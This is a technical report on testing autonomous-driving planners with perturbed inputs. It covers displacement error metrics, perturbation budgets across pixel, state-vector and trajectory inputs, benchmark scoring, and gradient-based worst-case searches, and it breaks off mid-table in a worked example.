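# Testing driving planners with perturbed inputs: displacement error against perturbation strength

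## What the test measures and what a planner is

The planner is the part of an automated car's system that produces, several times a second, a path for the next few seconds. It takes in sensor data, or a description of the scene from other software, and returns a series of future positions called waypoints. Researchers usually test planners on recorded or simulated traffic. In one family of tests, they add a limited disturbance to the input, run the planner again and measure in metres how far the path has moved. The disturbance may imitate ordinary conditions, such as camera noise or fog, or it may come from a search for the most damaging change. An input without a disturbance is called clean, as is the plan it produces.

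Planners differ in the inputs they receive. In the *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark, a planner receives images from eight cameras, a merged point cloud from five lidars (laser range sensors), the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation goal of left, straight or right. It outputs a four-second path. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used much smaller planners that take only 97 numbers: four for the car's own motion, three for its position relative to the lane, eight for each of the ten nearest road users, and ten flags that mark which of those ten slots hold a real object. Alpamayo R1, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested in *Lost in Fog*, is far larger, with ten billion parameters. It takes several camera views and the car's recent motion, and returns 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds and a written explanation of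 the manoeuvre.

Some systems return steering and acceleration commands instead of a path, so *UniAda* (2026), an attack on three such systems, reports steering errors in degrees. Calculating their displacement error in metres requires simulating how the car would move, and the same command can move the car differently at different speeds.

### Three designs

The older design splits the work among modules: perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), places the weakness of this design in the interfaces between modules. Engineers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with how good the resulting plan is. The interfaces are convenient for testers, who can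 insert a perturbation at each one. But results from different interfaces are hard to compare, because a disturbed camera image passes through two modules before it reaches the planner, while a disturbed object list passes through one or none.

An end-to-end system trains all its stages to improve the final path. Most such systems still have recognisable components. UniAD, a widely used example, has components for detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting, all trained to support planning. If every stage is differentiable, software can calculate how each camera pixel affects each waypoint. A search for damaging perturbations needs this information.

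A third design starts from a fixed list of candidate paths. A network scores each path for the current scene, and the system drives the one with the highest score. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge works roughly this way. Its network predicts how well each path would do on the benchmark's own checks, adds a score for resemblance to human driving, and selects the path with the best total. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents PDM-Closed, which also selects the highest-scoring candidate but scores with hand-written rules instead of a network. It generates fifteen new candidates for each scene by combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets (1 m left, centre, 1 m right).

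When a planner selects from a fixed list of candidate paths, displacement can jump as the perturbation gets stronger. A weak perturbation may leave the ranking unchanged, so the plan doesn't move at all, but a slightly stronger one can rank another candidate first. PDM-Closed's target speeds are 20% of the speed limit apart, so at a limit of 50 km/h two neighbouring candidates, once up to speed, separate by about 2.8 m every second. For planners that generate paths and then rank them with a scoring head, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a perturbation of strength 8/255 in the camera pixels changed the selected path in every scenario evaluated.

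### Planners and predictors

A planner chooses the car's own path, while a trajectory predictor forecasts the paths of other road users. The two are easy to confuse because both return waypoints and researchers score both with the same formulas. Much of the published evidence on perturbations concerns predictors. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers on that subject, most of which use displacement errors, and warns that these measures come from benign settings and show little about how an attack affects the car.

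Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested predictors in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They shifted the past positions of one nearby car by up to 1 m and measured the distance between its forecast path and the path it actually took. In their main example, the forecast shows the nearby car changing lanes when it is driving straight on, so the automated car brakes unnecessarily. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) constructs cases of the opposite and worse failure, in which the forecast shows the other vehicle passing clear when it is on a collision course.

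In both cases, the error in metres is in the predicted path of another road user. Its effect depends on how the planner uses the forecast. A 3 m error for a car two lanes away may not change the automated car's decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a forecast probably alters that decision when its average deviation reaches half a lane width, about 1.85 m. This threshold does not apply to a planner's output, because that output is the decision.

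The reliable way to tell whether a study tested a planner or a trajectory predictor is to check whose future positions the output contains. Titles and abstracts are a poor guide. Mohan and colleagues describe their task as trajectory prediction, but the output is the test car's own future path, so this report treats the models they tested as planners. Dauner and colleagues call the same task "ego-forecasting", where "ego" means the car under test.

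### Average and final displacement error

Let $\hat{p}_t$ be the planned position at waypoint $t$, $p_t$ the reference position at the same moment, and $T$ the number of waypoints. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last waypoint:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert_2$$

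If a plan's four waypoints lie 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 m from their reference points, the distances add up to 1.7 m, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 0.425 m. The final displacement error (FDE) is 1.0 m, the distance at the last waypoint. A plan that ran a constant 0.425 m to one side would have the same ADE but an FDE of 0.425 m, which is why many papers report both.

The reference path can be either the one a human driver took in the recording or the planner's own plan for the unperturbed input, called the clean plan. The plan shift is the distance from the clean plan, and it can be large even when the error against the human path hardly changes.

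### Perturbation strength, random noise and the worst case

Perturbation strength, written $\varepsilon$, is the radius of a set of allowed inputs around the clean input $x$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Mohan and colleagues use the maximum norm with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so all 97 of their numbers may change at once, each by at most 0.05 up or down. A test may narrow the set further, as Zhang and colleagues do by rejecting any perturbed path whose speed or acceleration falls outside the range of normal driving. The perturbation budget is the largest change that all these limits allow.

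There are two quite different questions to ask about such a set. If $\pi$ is the planner, $\delta$ the perturbation and $d$ a displacement measure, then a random test estimates the average of $d(\pi(x+\delta), \pi(x))$ over many draws of $\delta$. A worst-case test looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} d\big(\pi(x+\delta),\,\pi(x)\big)$$

The gap between the effects of random perturbations and those found by search grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the path responds linearly to $n$ inputs and equally strongly to each. Random changes of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically of order $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. A search picks every sign so that the effects add up, which gives $n\varepsilon$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 10 for a 97-number input and about 2,500 for a single colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Real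 planners are neither linear nor equally sensitive to every input, so these ratios are only illustrative, but they explain why a planner can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a change too faint to see.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested random perturbations by adding Gaussian noise to the camera images in 1,996 driving clips. The mean ADE against the recorded human path rose from 2.00 m on clean images to 2.30 m at the heaviest of four noise levels. Their noise level is a standard deviation, which describes the typical size of a draw but doesn't limit it, so it isn't a radius in the sense above. They deliberately left out searched perturbations, arguing that noise, fog and glare occur in routine driving while gradient-based attacks remain largely academic. That is a fair reason when testing how the car will cope with bad weather, but not when somebody may be tampering with the input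 or the tester wants to know the worst case.

Mohan and colleagues ran the worst-case kind of test on much simpler planners. On clean inputs, both ADE and FDE stayed below 0.08. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which perturbs the input in a single step, raised the FDE by 1.8 to 2.9 m. Projected gradient descent (PGD), here with ten small steps, often raised it by more than 5 m and in the worst case by nearly 8 m. Both methods had the same perturbation limit of 0.05, so the inputs that produced the larger errors were also within FGSM's limit, but its single step missed them. A published "worst case" is therefore only the worst that the search found, and the true maximum may be higher.

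The noise study and the search study used different planners, inputs and error measures, so the difference between their results (0.3 m and 8 m) does not show how much more error deliberately chosen perturbations cause than random ones.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded data and returns a plan, which the tester scores but the car never executes. In a closed-loop test, the car executes its plans, usually in simulation, and the next input depends on where the last plan took it. Small errors can then build up, or the planner can correct them. Dauner and colleagues found that the two kinds of test can rank planners in very different orders.

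A test is closed-loop if the plan has any effect on what happens next. Mohan and colleagues ran their planners in real time on an Audi Q8 in traffic, with live sensor data, but the plans never reached the car's controls, so the test was open-loop even though the car was moving.

Four names recur in this literature:

- nuScenes, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), is a dataset of 1,000 annotated driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, and researchers mostly use it for open-loop scoring of planners.
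- NAVSIM takes difficult moments from 120 hours of real driving, asks the planner for one four-second plan, and simulates the car following that plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements.
- CARLA, by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), is an open-source simulator of urban driving in which a planner can drive in closed loop.
- Bench2Drive, by Jia and colleagues (2024), is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of interactive scenario.

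Bench2Drive's main metric is the Driving Score, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes its route but hits one other vehicle scores 60 out of 100, because the penalty factor for that collision is 0.60.

NAVSIM falls between the two kinds of test. A simulated controller follows the plan, so collisions and departures from the road can occur, but the planner receives no new observations along the way and the other cars don't react. *S2Planner* (2026) states that the score evaluates one proposed path against a fixed future and doesn't measure long-horizon closed-loop driving.

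### The PDM score

NAVSIM's score, the PDM score or PDMS, takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners to which PDM-Closed belongs. For each scene it is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

All five terms lie between 0 and 1. NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) compares the distance the car covers along the route with the distance a rule-based planner could safely have covered. TTC (time-to-collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading. C (comfort) checks whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

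The multiplication matters most in a perturbation test. A clean plan with EP of 0.8 and full marks elsewhere scores 11/12, or 0.92. If a perturbation pushes the plan too close to another car, TTC goes to 0 and the score falls to 0.50. If the plan clips a parked obstacle and everything else holds, the score is 0.46. If it leaves the road, the score is 0, whether it left by ten centimetres or ten metres. Displacement error registers every centimetre but does not account for where the kerb is.

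The formula applies to single scenes, and *S2Planner* warns against applying it to the dataset averages that papers print. In the *NAVSIM* results, applying it to UniAD's averaged subscores gives 79.3, while UniAD's actual score is 83.4. The result is too low because scenes that fail one check tend to fail others as well, so multiplying the averages counts the same failures twice. On the same test set, the recorded human drivers score 94.8, and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 20.6.

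NAVSIM's second version uses a longer score, the extended PDM score (EPDMS), which isn't interchangeable with the first version's score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula, which adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms, and lane keeping and another comfort check to the average. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the second version also waives any check that the human driver failed in the same scene and adds a second stage with synthetic views from near where the first plan would have ended.

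### What a result has to state

A displacement in metres means little without the size of the disturbance that caused it, and readers can't tell from either number whether anyone would have been hurt. A usable result therefore includes the input change (with its norm and units), the plan change (with its reference path), and the consequence (a collision, a departure from the road or some other safety check). Mohan and colleagues report only ADE and FDE for each configuration, so their tests cover the input and plan changes but not the consequence.

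*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) covers all three. It gives UniAD position data with five levels of noise, from a standard deviation of 0.2 m with 0.5° of heading error up to 4 m with 10°, and reports both the displacement error of the plans and the collision rate. The paper proposes a method to recover the lost performance while the system runs. At the highest noise level, the method recovered 52.4% of the loss measured by collision rate but none of the loss measured by displacement error (−0.3%), so a test that measured only displacement would have missed the improvement.

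## Choosing the input to perturb and limiting the perturbation

Suppose a planner receives a speed of 12 m/s while the car is travelling at 10 m/s. The scene hasn't changed, so neither has the right plan, and any change in the planned path is an error. If the car really had sped up to 12 m/s, the planner would receive the same number, but the right plan would be different and returning the old path would be wrong. Testers therefore have to decide whether a perturbation represents a false measurement or a real change in the scene, because this determines which reference path is valid. The decision also narrows down the sensible limits, since the size of a speed sensor's error is unrelated to how far another driver could swerve.

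The result of a perturbation test can depend on which input is perturbed. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports tests on a version of VAD, an end-to-end planner, that takes the car's own speed as well as camera images. Corrupting the images hardly changed the plan, while altering the speed changed it strongly, and setting the speed to zero produced a plan in which the car almost stood still. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), setting the speed to zero raised VAD's displacement error by more than 800%. Zeroing the speed is a drastic change (an error of 14 m/s for a car at 50 km/h), but this planner would have appeared robust in a test that perturbed only the camera images, because it hardly used them.

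### Camera pixels

Each pixel of a colour image holds three values between 0 and 255, which testers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A strength of 8/255 in the maximum norm lets every value rise or fall by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, a change that is hard to see.

The 8/255 limit comes from image classification. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers that withstand perturbations, uses 8/255 for the 32-by-32-pixel images of the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had chosen both limits so that no perturbation within them would change an image's correct label. The same reasoning applies to planning, because a change of eight levels doesn't turn a clear road into a blocked one, so the reference path stays valid. But there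 is no reason specific to driving cameras to choose eight levels, and a tester who followed the ImageNet convention would use four.

*Off the Rails* attacks the planner by changing pixel values by up to 8/255, about 3% of their range, in the front camera image only. This models an attacker who intercepts the camera feed and alters it before it reaches the driving system. The paper also tests a simulated patch on a nearby vehicle. The patch's pixels may take any colour, but its area is limited to half of the vehicle's bounding box, the rectangle around the vehicle in the image. During the search for an effective patch, the software randomly rotates, shifts, scales and shears it, because a real patch would have to work from changing viewpoints. The two attacks have no common scale of strength, so a planner's results on them can only be reported side by side.

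Limits on changes to pixel values are poorly suited to small camera movements. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change in all the usual norms, because every edge lands on different pixels. A slightly loose camera mount would cause this kind of shift. To test for such faults, testers should set the limit as a shift in pixels or a rotation in degrees.

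### Converting between norms

Whereas the maximum norm limits each change separately, the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measures the perturbation as a whole. For an input of $n$ numbers,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

and the right-hand side is reached when every number changes by the full amount. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Croce and colleagues also run a ranking with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, which is a separate choice and not a conversion of 8/255. It allows every value to change by about 2.3 levels, or a single value to change by half its range. A network can pass under one of these limits and fail under the other.

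The conversion depends on image size. A colour image of 1600 by 900 pixels has 4.32 million values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 65. Doubling the resolution in both directions doubles the norm, although the change looks the same. A Euclidean limit therefore can't be interpreted without the image size and the number of cameras. Dividing the limit by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of values, gives the root-mean-square change per value, which doesn't depend on image size or the number of cameras.

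Published conversions between norms can be wrong. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) limits perturbations of nuScenes images to 0.2 in the maximum norm. It gives the matching limits as 240 for the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of all absolute changes) and 288,000 for the Euclidean norm. These two figures are swapped. A 1600 by 900 image has 1.44 million pixels, which gives $0.2 \times 1{,}440{,}000 = 288{,}000$ for the $\ell_1$ norm and $0.2 \times \sqrt{1{,}440{,}000} = 240$ for the Euclidean norm. The calculation also leaves out the three colour channels, which would raise the limits to 864,000 for the $\ell_1$ norm and about 416 for the Euclidean norm.

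The paper also does not give the scale of the 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.2 is a fifth of the range, or 51 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and the change is easy to see. If the values are first divided by their standard deviation, as in many image networks, 0.2 is roughly 12 levels. On raw values from 0 to 255, it is a fifth of one level, which is less than the camera can record.

UniAD's average error over three seconds was 1.08 m on clean images, 2.43 m after a PGD attack in the maximum norm, and 1.62 m after one in the Euclidean norm. A correctly converted Euclidean limit allows every perturbation that the maximum-norm limit allows, and more, so a complete search within it would find an error at least as large. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Either the five-step search missed stronger perturbations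 or the limits were not equivalent. VAD's error was larger after the Euclidean attack (1.24 m) than after the maximum-norm attack (0.93 m), so the figures don't show which norm is more dangerous.

### State vectors and mixed units

Some planners take a state vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of images. Localisation errors, tracking errors, outdated maps, or somebody with access to the software that compiles the vector can make these numbers wrong. A single $\varepsilon$ cannot limit the perturbation consistently across the entries, because they have different units. The table shows what an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 means for typical entries when the tester applies it to the raw values, as Mohan and colleagues did.

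| Entry | A change of 0.05 | Effect on the scene as described |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position in the lane | 5 cm | The car appears 5 cm to one side |
| Speed | 0.05 m/s | The car is 20 cm further along after 4 s |
| Acceleration | 0.05 m/s² | The car is 40 cm further along after 4 s |
| Heading | 0.05 radians, or 2.9° | A point 20 m ahead moves sideways by 1 m |
| Lane curvature | 0.05 per metre | A straight lane becomes a bend of 20 m radius and is about 9 m to the side after 20 m |
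| Flag for "this object is real" | A twentieth of the step from no to yes | None, since a real flag is either 0 or 1 |

A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ applied to every input in its own units is negligible for speed and enormous for curvature. A search perturbs whichever inputs move the plan most, so a large displacement at this limit may result more from the choice of units than from the planner. For example, writing positions in centimetres instead of metres would shrink their limit from 5 cm to 0.5 mm.

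Angles need particular care because the displacement they cause grows with distance. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (2026) presents a planner for tight manoeuvres, with a benchmark that uses a 2 cm safety buffer. Measured from the rear axle, each front corner of the paper's car is 3.88 m away, and at that distance an error of only 0.3° in heading uses up the whole buffer.

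The remedy is to give each entry its own scale $s_i$ and to limit every change in proportion to it:

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\, s_i \qquad \text{for every entry } i$$

Now $\varepsilon$ has no unit. One candidate for $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the entry in the training data, which is easy to obtain but reflects how varied the traffic was rather than how wrong the measurement can be. If speeds in a mixed dataset have a standard deviation of 5 m/s, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows an error of 0.25 m/s. In a dataset of steady motorway driving with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the same $\varepsilon$ allows 0.1 m/s for the same speed sensor.

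Measured sensor error is the better scale where the tester has it. If a car's typical errors are 10 cm in position, 0.2° in heading and 0.1 m/s in speed (invented but plausible figures), then $\varepsilon = 3$ allows 30 cm, 0.6° and 0.3 m/s, which is easy to recognize as three times the normal error. When *CW-ERM* (2022) disturbs the car's state to train a planner, it similarly treats position, heading and speed separately, adding random noise to each. It discards any disturbed state in which the car would be in a collision.

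Scaling doesn't help with entries that are not quantities. A flag, or a code number for "truck" or "cyclist", has no meaningful intermediate values. The tester can leave such entries alone, or change them and limit how many may change. Entries that depend on each other can also become inconsistent. If the list contains both an object's position and its distance from the car, perturbing them independently can place the object 20 m away according to one entry and 20.1 m away according to the other. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their attack on trajectory predictors by perturbing only positions and recalculating the features derived from them, such as velocity.

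### The past positions of another vehicle

Trajectory predictors and some planners take as input the positions of each nearby vehicle over the last second or more. Perturbation strength is then a distance in metres, usually applied to each recorded position. The perturbation can represent a false measurement caused by tracking error, or a real change in how the other vehicle is driven. Zhang and colleagues assume a real change, made by an attacker whose software calculates a path and steers a car exactly along it.

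Zhang and colleagues base their limit of 1 m on the width of the lane. In their data a lane is about 3.7 m wide and a car about 1.7 m, which leaves 1 m on either side of a car in the middle of its lane. *SA-Attack* (2024), a later attack on predictors, also uses a fixed limit of 1 m. This limit keeps each position inside the lane but doesn't restrict how the car moves between positions, so Zhang and colleagues need their second set of limits. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of speed, acceleration and jerk over the test dataset, and shrink the whole perturbation until every value lies within three standard deviations of the mean.

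Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, object that such statistics are too coarse. They note that the largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Positions recorded only a few times a second give poor estimates of acceleration, so a dataset contains accelerations that no car produced.

The time between recordings, $\Delta t$, also affects how much a limit in metres lets the acceleration change. Moving one recorded position by $e$ while its neighbours stay fixed changes the calculated acceleration by $2e/\Delta t^2$. With two recordings a second, a 1 m shift changes it by 8 m/s², which is equivalent to hard braking. With ten a second, the same shift changes it by 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

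Cao and colleagues therefore perturb the acceleration and curvature of the path, which the driver controls. They reconstruct a dense, smooth path through the recorded positions and calculate both quantities at each step. The search then changes them within limits taken from vehicle dynamics. The kinematic bicycle model, a simple vehicle model that merges each pair of wheels into one, converts the result back into positions, so a car could follow the perturbed path too.

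A limit on positions alone does not restrict other parts of this input that matter. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) examines which inputs the predictor Trajectron++ depends on most, then misleads it either with a one-step gradient perturbation of its map image or by setting another vehicle's most recent speed to zero. Either change made a planner that relied on the forecasts plan an abrupt stop.

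### The object list from perception

Each entry in the object list of a modular system has a position, a size, a heading and a class. Testers again measure perturbation strength in metres and degrees, but these units don't apply to a missing pedestrian or a phantom car. Neither error is a small change in any norm, so testers have to count such errors separately, for instance by allowing one missing object per scene.

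The list of detected objects that a planner receives can be wrong even without an attack. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) names unstable detections and the changing map as sources of noise in its planner's object data. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* that an attacker can also shift an object's position in the list on purpose. They optimise a fixed camouflage pattern for a car and render it into nuScenes scenes. As the viewing angle changes, the detector places the car progressively further to one side, as if it were cutting in. The attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. The attacker needs access to the detector, or to a similar one, but not to the planner.

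Their attack is a reason to limit how errors change over time as well as how large they are. Tracking software tends to suppress a jump in a single frame, whereas a steady drift looks like real motion. Testing with independent noise in each frame will not reveal this weakness, even if the noise is as large as the drift.

End-to-end planners pass learned features between their components, and these features have no units. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training* adds noise at five points inside UniAD during training, with a maximum-norm limit of 0.8 at one point and 0.1 at the other four. Such a perturbation can help engineers find a weak component, but it cannot represent a sensor error or an attacker of a given strength, because nobody can tell what a change of 0.1 in these features corresponds to on the road.

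### How physical limits change the measured error

The clearest measurement of the effect of such limits comes from tests on a trajectory predictor, Trajectron++. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked it under several kinds of limit in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, discussed earlier for its hidden collisions. They used 1,024 left turns that sixteen people had driven in a simulator, each across the path of an oncoming automated car. The automated car observes the turning car for 1.2 seconds and forecasts its path for the next 1.2 seconds. It makes the forecast at the last moment when it could still stop before the intersection.

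The turning car's past positions may move by up to 0.9 m, a limit derived in the same way as Zhang and colleagues' 1 m, but for a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 1.7 m wide. All versions of the attack search with PGD for 100 steps. The table shows results for the version that tries to maximise the ADE and compares each perturbed position with the recorded one at the same instant.

| What the search may change | ADE of the forecast | Mean acceleration of the perturbed past | Largest shift of a past position |
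|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | none |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 3.073 m | 49 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the future path constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

When the positions were perturbed directly, the turning car would have had to average more than five times the acceleration of gravity and turn in circles of 5 cm radius to follow the resulting path. Perturbing acceleration and curvature instead (by at most 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre) reduced the 4 m error to a quarter, although the past positions moved slightly further. Most of the original error therefore came from the jaggedness of the path, which no driver could reproduce, rather than from how far the positions had moved. That error is irrelevant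 to an attack carried out by driving a car, but it could still be useful for judging how well the predictor works when the tracker malfunctions.

The limits derived from dataset statistics, following Zhang and colleagues' method, hardly helped. Schumann and colleagues think this is mainly because the limits restrict the resulting acceleration but not how far it may differ from the original. They add that their dataset contains several collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosen any limit derived from it. The method might do better on ordinary driving, though the nuScenes figure from Cao and colleagues gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

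The last row deals with the reference path. After the attacker perturbs the turning car's past, the car may no longer be able to complete the recorded turn, so a forecast could differ from the recording and still be right. Schumann and colleagues therefore require that the car can continue on a drivable path close to the recorded one. Under this constraint the error falls to 0.250 m, about twice the clean value. Part of that fall occurs because the perturbation was much weaker. The search moved the past by 0.15 m at most, compared with 0.84 m.

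An attack can increase displacement error while reducing the number of forecast collisions. On clean inputs, the turning car hit the automated car in 1.5% of the forecasts. The attack on positions that produced 4.045 m of error lowered this to 0.7%, because it tended to shift the forecast away from the oncoming car.

Schumann and colleagues then changed the attack objective to steering the turning car into the automated car's path while keeping the forecast close to the clean one. When the search could change positions freely, the ADE was only 0.562 m, and the turning car's path led to a collision in about 74% of cases. The version with drivable inputs is more worrying because 72% of the paths ended in a collision even though it moved the past positions by about 7 cm at most and left the ADE at 0.123 m, practically the clean value.

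The ADE is low partly because the formula compares the forecast with the recorded future, and in this attack the car departs from that recording. An error measured against the path the car actually takes would be larger. The automated car keeps to its recorded path in this test and never brakes, so the collision rates count collision courses rather than crashes. Even if it could brake, it would have had only 1.2 seconds to react. The study also gives no collision rate for the unperturbed turns to compare these rates with.

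These results come from one predictor and one manoeuvre, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to a planner. However, a perturbation limit in metres that ignores how cars move can inflate the displacement several times over, and this problem applies to any planner that uses other vehicles' past positions.

### What the budget should represent

A perturbation budget can represent what an attacker can do, how large a sensor's errors are, or a fixed condition for comparing planners. Published tests often don't specify which is meant, and the familiar pixel limit is the most doubtful case. *Off the Rails* describes $\varepsilon$ as an imperceptibility budget for an attacker who alters the camera feed. But no one in an automated car watches the feed, so an attacker who controls it has no reason to stop at 3% and could replace the whole picture.

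Gilmer and colleagues made a general version of this objection in 2018. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that humans cannot notice, and found no compelling example. In their best-known case, researchers had worked out subtle alterations to stop signs to make classifiers misread them, but anyone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

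The limit on an attacker's perturbation has to be based on what the attacker can access. A patch is limited by its area and the colours a printer can produce. A hostile driver is limited by the lane and the car's dynamics, much as in the control-input attacks. An attacker who can alter the camera feed is limited only by the system's own plausibility checks, and if the system has none, there is no limit to test.

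A limit on simulated sensor noise should be based on measurements of the sensor's error. Random draws usually suit this kind of noise better than a worst-case search, because independent errors mostly cancel, while the search chooses errors that add up. The search still gives an upper bound on displacement error in principle, and it is more realistic when the errors share a cause, such as a miscalibrated camera.

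Noise can also be correlated over time. *Shift & Drift* (2026) adds disturbances to cars' motion in closed-loop simulation. Two learned planners lost about ten points more when the disturbance drifted than when it was independent at each step, and one of them gradually slid out of its lane into oncoming traffic. These disturbances acted on the car's motion rather than on the planner's inputs, but satellite positioning errors drift in a similar way, so a noise budget should state the noise's correlation over time as well as its size.

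The third use, as a fixed condition for comparison, is legitimate if testers label it as such. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls norm-limited perturbation a "toy game" but defends it as a clear and difficult problem for basic research, not as a model of real-world security. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to small norm-limited changes as necessary but not sufficient. That seems about right for planners. A planner has a defect if its plan moves by metres when the image has changed by 3% and the road is the same, whether or not anyone could exploit it. But staying steady under that change is an easy test, and a planner that passes it may still fail because of a dirty lens or a car that drifts 7 cm in its lane.

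## Searching for the worst perturbation within the limit

After setting the budget, the tester has to find the perturbation within it that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; L\big(\pi(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and the loss $L$ measures how bad a plan is. The loss defines the attack objective. It may be the displacement from the human path or a measure of unsafe behaviour, and a perturbation that maximises one can leave the other almost unchanged. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this maximisation both to attack networks and to train more robust ones.

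Testers usually cannot find the exact worst perturbation for a neural network. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) contrast this worst case with the average case, where a few hundred random draws give a good estimate. Random draws are a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million draws have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers therefore usually follow the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each input value.

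### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once, at the clean input, and changes every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\pi(x))\big)$$

The FGSM perturbation would be the exact worst case in the maximum norm if the loss were linear in the inputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, FGSM was meant to demonstrate how nearly linear networks are and was not intended as a strong test.

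Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\pi(x+\delta_k))\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ returns the perturbation to the budget. In the maximum norm, it simply cuts any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$.

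### A planner with two inputs

Take an invented planner with two inputs, each of which may be wrong by up to one unit in either direction. The last planned waypoint lies $s$ metres to the left of the human driver's, where

$$s = 0.05 + \delta_1 + 0.2\,\delta_2 - \delta_1\delta_2$$

The loss is the FDE, which here is $|s|$. On the clean input, the plan ends 5 cm to the left.

The gradient of $s$ is $(1-\delta_2,\; 0.2-\delta_1)$. At the clean input both parts are positive, so FGSM raises both inputs to their limit. At that point the product term cancels most of the gain, and the error is only 0.25 m. PGD with steps of 0.25 goes elsewhere:

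| Step | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 m |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 m |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 m |
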